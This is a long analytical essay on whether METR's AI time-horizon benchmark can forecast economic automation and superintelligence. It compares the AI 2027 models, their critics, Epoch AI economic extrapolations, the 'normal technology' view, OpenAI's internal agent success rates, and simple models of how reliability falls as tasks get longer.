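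However, METR's horizon depends on how often the AI succeeds, not on whether a person would do better. If the AI's success rate keeps falling toward zero as tasks get longer, it will drop below half at some finite length. That length could keep growing, to a thousand years and then a million, without ever becoming infinite. The original AI 2027 forecast acknowledged this and expressed uncertainty about whether horizons on METR's definition would ever be infinite.

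The reply is correct about METR's definition, but it does little to delay the projected date of superintelligence. An AI with a 1,000-year horizon on realistic work would be extraordinarily powerful, and a horizon that started at one hour and doubled every four months would reach that length in about seven years. The infinite-horizon argument also assumes that AI will surpass people at tasks of every length. Someone who doubts that could accept the argument's logic and conclude that the current trend will never lead to an AI that does.

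Even if growth must eventually become superexponential, it is unclear from the argument when that will happen. In METR's 2025 paper, an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Lifland says his belief in eventual superexponential growth is not very sensitive to past data. As a warning sign, he expects success rates to start falling less steeply as tasks get longer. This did not seem to be happening yet when he spoke to AXRP.

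### What faster doublings do to the date

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the pattern of growth. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of roughly one hour in February 2026. A work year of 2,000 hours is about 11 doublings away. At four months each, they would take 44 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the first takes 4 months, the second 3.6, the third 3.24 and so on. When the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before, *n* doublings take

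$$t = T\,\frac{1-r^{n}}{1-r}$$

With *T* = 4, *r* = 0.9 and *n* = 11, this comes to about 27 months.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings from one hour | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 work month (167 hours) | 7.4 | 30 months (August 2028) | 22 months (December 2027) |
| 1 work year (2,000 hours) | 11.0 | 44 months (October 2029) | 27 months (May 2028) |
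| 3 work years | 12.6 | 50 months (April 2030) | 29 months (July 2028) |
| 125 work years | 17.9 | 72 months (February 2032) | 34 months (December 2028) |
| Infinite | no finite number | never | 40 months (June 2029) |

If each doubling keeps taking less time than the last, the required horizon hardly affects the forecast date. Raising it from one work year to 125 adds seven months, compared with more than two years if doublings are steady. The accelerating trend reaches an infinite horizon four months before the steady trend reaches one work year.

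This rough calculation also suggests that the faster METR trend probably moved Kokotajlo's forecast more than the lower requirement did. Cutting the requirement from three years to one brings the date forward by about six months if doublings are steady and two months if they accelerate. Shortening the first doubling from 5.5 months to 4 brings a one-year horizon forward by 16 months if doublings are steady and 10 months if they accelerate. The full model also allows for slower growth in computing power and for AI's help with research, so its dates may differ from those in the table.

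Small changes in the rate of acceleration have large effects on the forecast. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before, AI can complete tasks that take a person a work year after 34 months. If each doubling takes 10% more time, reaching that length takes 74 months, and reaching 125 work years takes about 15 years.

The AI Futures Model sets this rate with a "doubling difficulty growth factor", which is how much effective compute each doubling of the horizon requires compared with the one before. At 0.9, each doubling requires 10% less. At 1, each requires the same amount, and growth is exponential. Kwa pointed out in METR's note on limitations that this parameter can move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. Kokotajlo's version was less sensitive. In December 2025, switching to exponential growth moved his date from 2029 to 2034, or to 2030 if he also assumed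 a doubling time of about four months.

A 22-year gap caused by one poorly measured number is a serious problem for anyone using the horizon to predict when superintelligence will arrive. Lifland says the method's two biggest limitations are the difficulty of setting this factor and disagreement about the required horizon. He set the factor by estimating how hard various jumps in task length would be, without looking at what his estimates implied for it, and gave some weight to fitting past data. He assigned a 90% probability to superexponential growth in the newer model, up from 45% in the original.

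In February 2026, Kwa published an alternative that doesn't use the horizon, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. The model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It assumes that AI could already do between a quarter and a half of AI research tasks in January 2026, and that this share follows an S-curve as effective compute grows. If AI does a fraction *f* of the tasks and the speed of people's work on the rest limits progress, research labor becomes 1/(1 − *f*) times as productive. Automating half the tasks doubles productivity, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100.

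Kwa's model was deliberately conservative. It assumed that AI never automates all of the work, and it left out growth in the horizon. Even so, the median date for 99% automation was 2032, and in most simulations research output rose 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. The inputs were mostly educated guesses, but the results suggest that the case for rapid automation of AI research doesn't depend on the infinite-horizon argument.

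The horizon may not be the best way to forecast the automation of AI research. Kwa expects direct estimates of uplift to give narrower ranges. Kokotajlo would rather extrapolate coding uplift if good measurements existed for the past few years. He used the horizon because he considered it the best single source of evidence available.

### The critique of the AI 2027 models

The most detailed published criticism of the original forecasts is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), in which titotal, a computational physicist, examined the equations and code. The superexponential version started with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, and made each doubling take 10% less time than the last. With those settings, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whatever its starting length, even a nanosecond.

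titotal accepted that such a curve could be a useful approximation over a short period, but saw no good reason to choose it. The forecasters had put about 40% of their probability on it, with no uncertainty about the 10%. titotal then fitted two superexponential curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. Both fitted closely, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

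Another objection concerned how much AI speeds up research. When run backward, the model implied that AI progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had separately guessed that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster. titotal also found that a graph the group had shared to illustrate its forecast did not come from the model.

Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that the graph was misleading, dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth and paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. But they rejected titotal's main conclusion, arguing that a forecast limited to factors with good data would omit very important ones. They found titotal's alternative curve less plausible than their own and still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much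 of the dispute to different views about how closely a model must match past data, and says titotal sometimes asked for too much.

titotal was right that the data could not justify the curve, and Lifland has since said something similar. He told AXRP that timelines will unavoidably depend on people's intuitions until more of them agree on which trend to extrapolate and what level of it counts as an Automated Coder. The largest correction came from elsewhere in the model, though. With Lifland's median settings, the original superexponential version predicted a superhuman coder, a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, in January 2027. The December 2025 model predicted one in December 2031. About two of those five years came from reducing the effect of AI's help with research, since the original had not properly allowed for diminishing returns. Changes to the parameters, mostly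 those for horizon growth, accounted for about one.

The measurements so far can't show whether the doublings are steady or accelerating. From 15 minutes in early 2025, the 80% horizon would reach about 1 hour 35 minutes a year later with steady doublings every 4.5 months, and about 1 hour 55 minutes with accelerating doublings. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was lower than both, at a little over an hour, but it nearly doubled when METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success. After two years, the horizon would be about 10 hours on the steady curve and 38 hours on the accelerating one, so measurements from early 2027 could be more informative. But a steady trend with a doubling time of 3.6 months would give about 25 hours by then, so a result in that range could fit either pattern.

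## The view that it forecasts neither well

Forecasts that use METR's chart, whether of economic effects or of superintelligence, start from the length of task AI can do today. If that length holds only for tasks like METR's, these forecasts start from the wrong figure. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, raised this problem in May 2025.

### The missing automation

When Ho (2025) published *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, the best models had a 50% horizon of about an hour. Ho pointed out that most emails take less than an hour to write, yet billions of people still write their own. If AI could do most one-hour tasks, it should already have automated a great deal of work. It had not, so Ho concluded that METR's horizon could not apply to work in general.

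Ho borrowed an example from Tamay Besiroglu, who imagined applying METR's method to chess. It would have given the computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days, and today's chess programs horizons of decades. Yet a computer that could match hours of human thought at chess was useless for most office work. The conversion from chess ratings to human thinking time was speculative, but the point holds even if the conversion is far off. Some researchers at the time thought solving chess would be a big step toward AGI, and Ho wonders whether the focus on software is the same mistake.

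Horizons also vary widely by type of task, even within a single generation of AI models. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, and put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. By some measures, only about 35% of the tasks in the US economy can be done remotely, and software tasks are a small share of those.

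Missing context is another obstacle. Ho looked through some emails from the previous year and asked why AI had not handled them. AI could write a plausible reply faster than any person, but it lacked information about what people had said in earlier conversations and what Ho wanted from a possible job or project. Supplying this information might mean recording people's conversations, which raises privacy and security problems. Context is also why automating every one-second task would not automate the economy. Any job can be divided into such tasks, but someone would still have to combine them and work out which one caused a failure.

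The weak step in Ho's argument is the assumption that employers would quickly use AI that could do the work. Ho considered this and cited a survey in which 27% of respondents had never intentionally used AI at work. Of these, 58% said AI tools were "not helpful, required or used for their work", while only 14% said they didn't understand how to use them. But people could give the first answer either because AI tools wouldn't help them or because their employer hasn't adopted tools that would.

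This weakness has become more serious because the horizon has since grown from an hour to about a work week, faster than most firms could reorganize. AI companies are a better test, since they use their own models immediately. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Slow adoption can't explain that result, so it supports Ho's conclusion better than Ho's original argument did.

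### The chart and other evidence

Cole Wyeth complained in April 2025 that people who expected AGI soon were relying on METR's chart because little else supported their view. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* lists other evidence they could have used, including interest rates, stock prices, expert forecasts and the long history of wrong predictions that AGI was near. Most of that evidence pointed to AGI arriving later.

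Wyeth also argued that the chart itself did not imply superintelligence before 2030. On METR's original trend, AI would complete month-long tasks between late 2028 and early 2031. Important new ideas take at least a month to develop, and perhaps as long as a PhD, so Wyeth estimated from the trend that human-level AI would arrive between mid-2030 and 2040. To get an earlier date, forecasters had to assume that AI would speed up AI research. Wyeth called this assumption subtly circular, because faster trial and error leads to AGI only if trial and error with current methods would have reached it anyway.

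Readers objected that interest rates are poor evidence about AGI, and Wyeth agreed that they were unreliable. One of the people behind AI 2027 replied that the scenario was nearly finished before METR's paper came out, and that the chart was a slight relief because it suggested later dates. So the chart had not displaced other evidence in the forecast Wyeth was mainly criticizing. Wyeth's complaint fits the group's later model better, because that model starts from METR's time horizons.

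Another reader predicted that the trend would bend upward as AI became able to do more of the work in machine learning research. Wyeth answered that such help should already show up in METR's data, and that progress seemed to be slowing. The horizon's doubling time has since fallen from seven months to under four. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also supports the reader's prediction. Its main estimate, as summarized in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably accounts for most of the difference. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

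In 2026, Wyeth added a note to the post: "It looks like I was wrong!" Wyeth didn't specify which claims were wrong, but the prediction of a slowdown clearly was. The circularity objection is weaker than before but still has some merit, because faster progress with current methods doesn't prove that those methods lead to AGI.

Steve Newman thought METR's original result was evidence against the most aggressive AGI forecasts but otherwise provided little information about AGI. He adjusted the horizon for two differences between METR's measurements and useful work. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% shortens it about fivefold. METR had also found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff on the same tasks, because the staff knew the code, so Newman shortened the horizon by a further factor of ten. Making up the combined factor of 50 takes 5.6 doublings, or about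 40 months at seven months each. Allowing for messier tasks and for work outside software, he expected AI to take at least ten years to become fully human-level across a broad range of tasks.

A reader replied that the penalty for unfamiliar code shrinks as tasks get longer, since someone with a month to spend has time to learn the code. The factor might then be between two and four. With a factor of three and doublings every 3.6 months, Newman's 40-month delay becomes 14 months. At that doubling rate, his original factor of 50 would mean a delay of 20 months. His allowance for messy work and other fields is harder to reduce, because it did not depend on METR's doubling time.

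Another reply disputed the idea that the chart is of little use for forecasting AGI, arguing that it can be a good reason to revise a predicted date even if it is a poor basis for choosing one. If METR had found that AI was 20 years from completing month-long software tasks, many people would have taken this as a reason to expect AGI later. Finding that it was only five years away should then make the same people expect AGI sooner, unless they had expected even faster progress.

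### Extrapolating economic trends instead

Ege Erdil proposed using economic data to forecast advanced AI. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, he estimated when AI would fully automate remote work, meaning all the jobs people can do from home. No benchmark measures this, so he looked for the revenue that would go with it.

Labor receives about 60% of US GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The US produces about a quarter of world output, which suggests that such jobs pay $30 trillion a year worldwide. Erdil lowered this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer of these jobs. He then extrapolated the revenue of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, because it reflects spending by many AI developers and the company reports it every quarter.

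If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 it had grown roughly in a straight line, adding about $20 billion of annualized revenue each quarter. At that pace, reaching $20 trillion would take centuries. Erdil thought a path between these two was most plausible, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles. Each doubling then takes 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as long as the one before. Going from $100 billion, roughly what buyers spent on Nvidia's chips in 2024, to $20 trillion takes about seven and a half doublings. If the first takes a year, all of them together take about 30 years.

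Erdil's own median estimate was about 20 years, with a 30% chance of 10 years or less. A separate calculation supported it. He expected that AI would at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaced. In 20 years, on current price trends, spending $10 trillion a year on data centers would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains.

He expected revenue growth to slow mainly because it had slowed for internet companies after the internet boom. Their combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but after adjusting for inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000.

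AI companies' spending shows little sign of such a slowdown so far. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. This spending is revenue for chip and cloud companies, and it is growing faster than the yearly doubling behind Erdil's seven-to-eight-year figure. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. In early 2025, Erdil estimated the whole AI industry's revenue at probably the low tens of billions of dollars a year. But two fast-growing customers can't establish the trend for the whole market, and a year and a half is a short test of a 20-year forecast.

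One reader of the essay objected that Nvidia's revenue measures what people put into AI rather than what they get out of it. This is a serious problem for a forecast of automation, because investors can pay for chips for years before the chips replace any labor. Official statistics have problems too. In August 2026 Epoch AI estimated that US GDP growth figures were about 0.3 percentage points too low because they left out most of the income Nvidia generates in the US, and it thought the gap could widen to two points by 2028.

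Erdil also expected no substantial acceleration in economic or algorithmic progress until AI had automated much of the economy. METR's assessment of Anthropic is evidence against this, since AI is still far from automating that much. The assessment doesn't test his doubts about a "software-only singularity", in which AI research accelerates without much more computing power. He gave about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the world's stock of computing power no more than doubled. Anthropic's speed-up was only twofold, and its computing budget was growing rapidly at the time.

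### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor have a more general reason to distrust capability measures. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy gradually. People first invent a method, then build products with it, then start using them, and finally reorganize their work around them. Language models belong to the first stage and AI code editors to the second. METR's chart measures progress only in the first stage. Narayanan and Kapoor think the last stage has the largest effects and happens only as fast as people and institutions can change.

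This position conflicts with Ho's argument. If economic effects come years after the capability, their absence in 2025 is weak evidence that AI couldn't do one-hour tasks. Slow adoption and limited capability could each explain part of the missing automation, but the more slow adoption explains, the weaker the evidence against METR's numbers.

In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) apply their view to the profession where AI has advanced furthest. They divide software work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering a product that someone takes responsibility for. AI speeds up the building, but better AI alone won't automate the other two parts. They therefore reject the idea that mass layoffs will begin once AI reaches some level of capability.

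They also cite a survey of over 1,000 executives, in which 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI and only 2% because of AI they were actually using. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that chief executives have radically changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments. If companies cut jobs because they expect AI to improve, employment could fall as horizons rise even though AI isn't doing the work, which complicates any test of the horizon as an economic forecast.

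AI companies' accounts partly support this division of labor. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that its system could carry out well-defined research tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to deploy models. But evidence about agents that handle a few days of work doesn't show what would happen with agents that handle a year of it, and deciding what to build might be easier to automate than Narayanan and Kapoor think.

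Narayanan applied the same reasoning to superintelligence that autumn, after Anthropic published a chart of how much research its staff delegate to AI. He argued that delegating tasks is different from automating them, and that automating tasks doesn't automate the whole process or guarantee faster progress. He pointed to software teams that now have AI write almost all their code. They release software moderately faster, but it is unclear whether users are better off. He expects that even if AI did every task that someone could specify, people would remain essential for the work between tasks, which is hard to write down.

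However, in the latest full statement of the position, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example from recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He takes the possibility seriously but doubts that any milestone in a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. Forecasters of superintelligence expect such a discontinuity. The framework therefore explains why the horizon is a poor guide to jobs, but whether it is also a poor guide to superintelligence depends on how likely recursive self-improvement is. That likelihood can't be determined from the history of electricity.

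### A wrong level and a useful slope

Ho did not dismiss the chart altogether. Like METR, Ho put more weight on the doubling time, which would not change if the horizon were off by a constant error. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's main result should have come from the messier half of its tasks. No model in the original paper succeeded on that half more than 30% of the time. But, as Todd noted, AI was improving about as quickly on those tasks as on the others.

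This defense works only if the gap between benchmarks and real work stays about the same. Thomas Kwa of METR replied to Ho that horizons grow at significantly different rates in different fields, but he predicted that tasks closer to economic output would be harder by a constant factor and improve at similar rates. Around the same time, however, he guessed that horizons would double every three to four months on well-defined tasks that companies can train on, and every seven months on more realistic ones. METR's latest figure of 3.6 months fits his guess for well-defined tasks. If he is also right about realistic tasks, horizons grow about tenfold a year on benchmarks and a little over threefold on realistic work, so the gap roughly triples every year.

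Computers improved at chess for decades while barely improving at most other work, so neither their skill at chess nor how fast it improved was a good guide to their progress elsewhere. There is more reason to expect language models to improve at many tasks together, because one model can write code, summarize documents and answer questions. But training on checkable tasks could still make them improve unusually fast at software.

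The strongest evidence against the skeptics is their record of forecasting capabilities. Wyeth saw a slowdown just before progress sped up, and Newman's 40-month adjustment assumed doublings that took twice as long as recent ones. Even people who expected rapid progress guessed too low. Cotra's January 2026 forecast was out of date by March. She noted that Opus 4.6 had at least once solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and that it solved four of them reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. These projects had unusually precise specifications, and the agents did better on them than their measured horizons suggested. So the horizon can understate what AI can do on such projects, even while it overstates what AI can do in an ordinary job.

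## Whether benchmark horizons carry over to real work

Both forecasts require converting horizons on METR's tasks into horizons on real work. Forecasting economic impact requires this conversion for nearly every kind of paid work. Forecasting superintelligence at first requires it only for research at a handful of AI companies, though superintelligence itself would have to be good at everything else too. A gap between the benchmark and real work can therefore make one forecast badly wrong and barely affect the other.

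### How METR's tasks differ from jobs

METR writes its tasks so that someone who has never seen the project can do them from the instructions. Most employees rely on earlier conversations, unwritten habits and familiarity with their own code or customers. METR therefore warns that an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. If an outsider needs 5 to 18 times as long as an employee, as METR's contractors did, an employee could do eight hours of the outsider's work in about 27 to 96 minutes.

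Missing context should be less of a problem at an AI company than in most workplaces, because much of what a researcher needs to know is in code, logs and documents that an agent can read. Some anecdotal evidence for this comes from OpenAI, where several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers troubleshoot experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, apparently because coding agents are good at this troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding sessions. A nurse or a shop manager learns much more of the job from other people, so missing context probably weakens the economic forecast more than the superintelligence forecast.

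METR's tasks also come with clear instructions, and people at OpenAI still decide what instructions to give agents. Researchers there used agents for more kinds of work between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the agents' output. A firm can pay someone to write instructions and still save money on the rest of the job. A superintelligence would have to work out for itself what needed doing, so the agents' small role in planning matters more for the later steps of the superintelligence forecast.

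Each task's scoring program can check that code gives the right answers, but it is much worse at assessing whether a colleague could understand and build on the code. In follow-up work, agents performed substantially worse when METR scored their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

Automatic grading also lets AI companies train for the benchmark. A gradable benchmark will overstate real-world ability unless METR builds more realistic tasks than the companies build for training, which METR considers hard. METR also mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two, which could favor the kinds of work where AI is about to improve. Some AI research has a built-in test, such as whether a change makes a model train faster. Fewer office jobs have such a test, so the grading problem probably weakens the economic forecast more than the superintelligence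 forecast, except where research depends on judgment.

METR's agents work alone, while OpenAI's researchers often step in to help theirs. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. In this respect the benchmark is harder than a job, where a colleague can correct an agent that has misunderstood. An agent that needs occasional correction can still be very useful to an employer, but it gives less support to the forecast that AI research will run much faster than people can follow.

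In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports a more direct test. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. A model that falls short of an employee can still save employees time, so the result counts most heavily against the idea that a manager could hire digital workers by the hundred.

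### Work outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates horizons from benchmarks in other fields. In July 2025, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, math contests, competitive programming and METR's own software tasks. These horizons were doubling every two to six months. Software was therefore fairly typical of problems whose answers a program can check.

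Horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software in visual computer use, where an agent looks at a screen and operates ordinary programs or websites. METR attributes this partly to poor perception. But the horizons for computer use were growing at about the same rate as the others, so the gap is equivalent to a delay of five to seven doublings. At four months per doubling, computer use would be about two years behind software.

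The self-driving horizon grew much more slowly, doubling about 0.6 times a year, or once every 20 months. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows 2.3-fold. An economist who assumed that self-driving lags software by a fixed time would therefore be further off every year.

METR did not find clearly slower-than-exponential progress in any field it examined. It also doubted whether a time horizon makes sense for every field. For example, models could answer questions about hour-long videos more than half the time, but a video's length is a poor measure of how hard it is to answer questions about it.

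These differences weaken the economic forecast more than the superintelligence forecast. Office workers spend much of their time in programs built for a screen and a mouse, while an AI researcher can do a great deal by typing commands. Driving matters to the economy but hardly at all to writing experiments. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A thousandfold difference is about ten doublings, which would take the slower field three years even at the pace of METR's November estimate. A GDP forecaster would need to know roughly where each large occupation falls in that range.

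The lack of any link between price and success on SWE-Lancer suggests that, even in software, the size of a job may not indicate whether an agent can do it. That would make the horizon less useful to an employer deciding which jobs to give to agents. An AI company can test its agents on its own work instead of relying on the horizon.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

In November 2026, OpenAI updated its figures on how often coding agents complete the research tasks that its staff give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated rates of success without human intervention:

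| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates are less precise than METR's, because nobody designed the tasks as a test. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It sorted tasks by its estimate of how long a person would need. It has since changed the method, and it cautions that researchers may also have changed what they delegate. The figures understate the improvement if researchers gave agents harder tasks as they came to trust them, and overstate it if researchers learned not to assign tasks that agents usually fail.

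Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents completed 79% of tasks that required monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that required writing code to serve finished models to users.

METR's formula can turn the rates in the table into rough horizons. If the two groups of tasks typically take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the formula gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes for March and about 2 hours 10 minutes for October. The horizon would then have doubled every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but faster than the seven months in its original paper. These estimates are crude because each curve has only two points. Still, they suggest that agents are quickly getting better at real research tasks, though they started from a much shorter horizon than the work week on METR's chart. At five months per doubling, OpenAI's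 agents would reach a horizon of one work month around May 2029, nearly two years later than METR's trend suggests.

At 80% success, Naam found gaps of 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google, using ECI scores to estimate how each company's models would do on METR's tasks. A separate estimate for the frontier on September 1 was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

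OpenAI's October rates support a number this small. The curve fitted to them reaches 80% success at about 16 minutes, compared with 13 minutes for March, so the 80% horizon barely grew while the 50% horizon more than doubled. This fits the slow growth that Naam found in OpenAI's 80% horizon, and shows how much that finding depends on the success rate chosen. Agents became much better at tasks of several hours, but the curve also became flatter. The 80% figures are weaker evidence than the rates themselves, because they come from extending a curve based on tasks of two to eight hours down to a quarter of an hour.

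One of the three objections Naam responds to is that the ECI may not be the ideal measure for this comparison. METR's results suggest this explains little of the gap. A 50% horizon of a work week would correspond to an 80% horizon of about eight hours at the ratio in METR's original paper (about 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes), or a little under four hours at the ratio METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 (about 18 times).

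Critics also suggested that Anthropic might be far ahead of both companies. Such a lead can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare benchmark and internal results for the same models. But it could matter a great deal for superintelligence, since only one company has to automate its research for the forecast to come true. Naam complains that Anthropic has not released comparable data. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the company's new model, finds that some parts of AI research are becoming automated, but that people remain involved and there is no significant end-to-end acceleration. METR, by contrast, found that AI had probably contributed most of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic.

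The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Some research tasks have no solution, and others lack information the agent needs. If 15% of tasks are like this, an agent must complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With the *β* of 0.8 estimated earlier for GPT-5, the 80% horizon on tasks that can be done would then be 5.7 times the measured one. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible at every length, no agent could have an 80% horizon. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a large part of the 33-fold gap at 80%, but much less of the gap at 50%.

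Familiarity with the code may explain much of the remaining gap. METR times newcomers, while OpenAI's estimates may assume someone who already knows the company's code. If so, adjusting for METR's figure that newcomers take 5 to 18 times as long would shrink the gap from 33-fold to between twofold and sevenfold. That would make METR's measurements look better, but it wouldn't make the forecasts more reliable, because AI companies and other employers both pay people who already know the work.

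A 33-fold gap weakens the forecast of superintelligence more directly, because it comes from the research that agents would have to automate. But forecasters have already allowed for some of it. Lifland required an 80% horizon of about 125 work years for an Automated Coder partly because he expected METR's tasks to be easier than real projects. Dividing by 33 reduces this to nearly four years of real work, and reduces Kokotajlo's newer requirement of one work year to about 60 hours. To accept Kokotajlo's date, a forecaster has to believe that an AI is close to replacing all of a company's software engineers once it can reliably complete real tasks that take a person a week and a half.

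Agents can be very valuable to a company long before that point. EconoTimes reports that the median OpenAI researcher would hypothetically give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to keep frontier coding agents. The median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 at list prices in October, up from just over $600 in mid-August. More expensive models may explain some of this increase. But customers will evidently pay a lot for agents that fail about half of two-to-four-hour tasks when left alone, so a low internal horizon is not a good reason to expect low revenue.

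### Tasks that require judgment

Kinniment and colleagues say the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. One reason for the difficulty is that some work has to be scored by people. In METR's November tests of judgment, researchers had to score the evaluations the models designed, because no program could have determined that none of them was useful.

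Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, who helped develop the view of AI as normal technology, welcomed METR's move toward more creative tasks. He was not surprised that models did badly on open-ended work, but said a fuller understanding would take much more research.

A score of zero shows that current models are bad at designing evaluations for METR, but it gives little indication of how long that will last, because METR can't work out a doubling time from a test that every model fails completely. The next models might produce one useful evaluation in ten, or still none. The test also requires context as well as judgment. METR's staff know which evaluations they already have and what they would do with a new one, so a talented outsider might do poorly too.

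Scoring philosophical arguments is easier to interpret because people did the same task and did it better. The task is very different from most paid work, but it requires recognizing good arguments, which matters in many jobs and in research.

These results weaken the superintelligence forecast more than the economic one. Most firms can keep a person to make the difficult choices and let agents do the rest. AI companies can also do this, but then the speed of their research depends on how quickly people make good decisions. Designing useful evaluations is part of AI research, so an AI that can't do it can't automate the whole process, even if it can finish very long coding tasks.

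### Reliability

Both forecasts also depend on how quickly an agent's horizon shrinks when it has to succeed more often. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested a simple model in which an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour of human work that a task contains. If it survives 40 hours of work half the time, it survives 80 hours a quarter of the time. With a 50% horizon of *H*, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

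$$p(t) = 2^{-t/H}$$

and the longest task it completes with probability *p* is

$$t_p = H\log_2\frac{1}{p}$$

With a 50% horizon of 40 hours, this gives about 13 hours at 80% and 35 minutes at 99%.

Long tasks might instead be hard because they are more likely to contain one very difficult step. Suppose each of a task's *n* steps has a random difficulty, and the agent's ability equals the highest of *m* draws from the same distribution. The agent succeeds if its ability exceeds the difficulty of the hardest step. The highest of all *m* + *n* draws is equally likely to be any of them, so the agent succeeds with probability *m*/(*m* + *n*). If the number of steps is proportional to task length, the result is METR's formula with *β* equal to 1.

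For a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the two models and METR's curve with GPT-5's *β* of about 0.8 give these horizons:

| Success rate | Constant risk per hour | Hardest step decides | METR's curve, *β* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 hours | 10 hours | 7 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 4.4 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 98% | 70 minutes | 49 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 24 minutes | 8 minutes |

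GPT-5's measured 50% and 80% horizons are further apart than either simple model predicts. Given its 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, the constant-risk model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes and the hardest-step model predicts 34 minutes, but the measured figure is 25 minutes, according to tdo. For Opus 4.6, the constant-risk model predicts an 80% horizon of nearly four hours from a 50% horizon of 12 hours, but METR estimated little more than one hour. Part of the difference may arise because a few failures on easy tasks affect METR's fitted curve.

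Another possible explanation is that much of the risk of failure depends on the kind of task. GPT-5 always passed some tasks close to its 50% horizon and always failed others. An agent like this can't do some short tasks but can do some long ones, so its average success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. A constant risk of failure per hour therefore describes its record poorly.

This helps an employer who can find out which tasks the agent always passes. But METR runs each task too few times to identify those tasks reliably, since an agent with a true success rate of 70% would pass six times in a row about one time in eight. METR estimates that measuring horizons at a 99% success rate would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, more than its whole suite contained in January 2026. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. A firm could do this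 kind of testing for its own work only if that work is repetitive, such as handling thousands of similar invoices.

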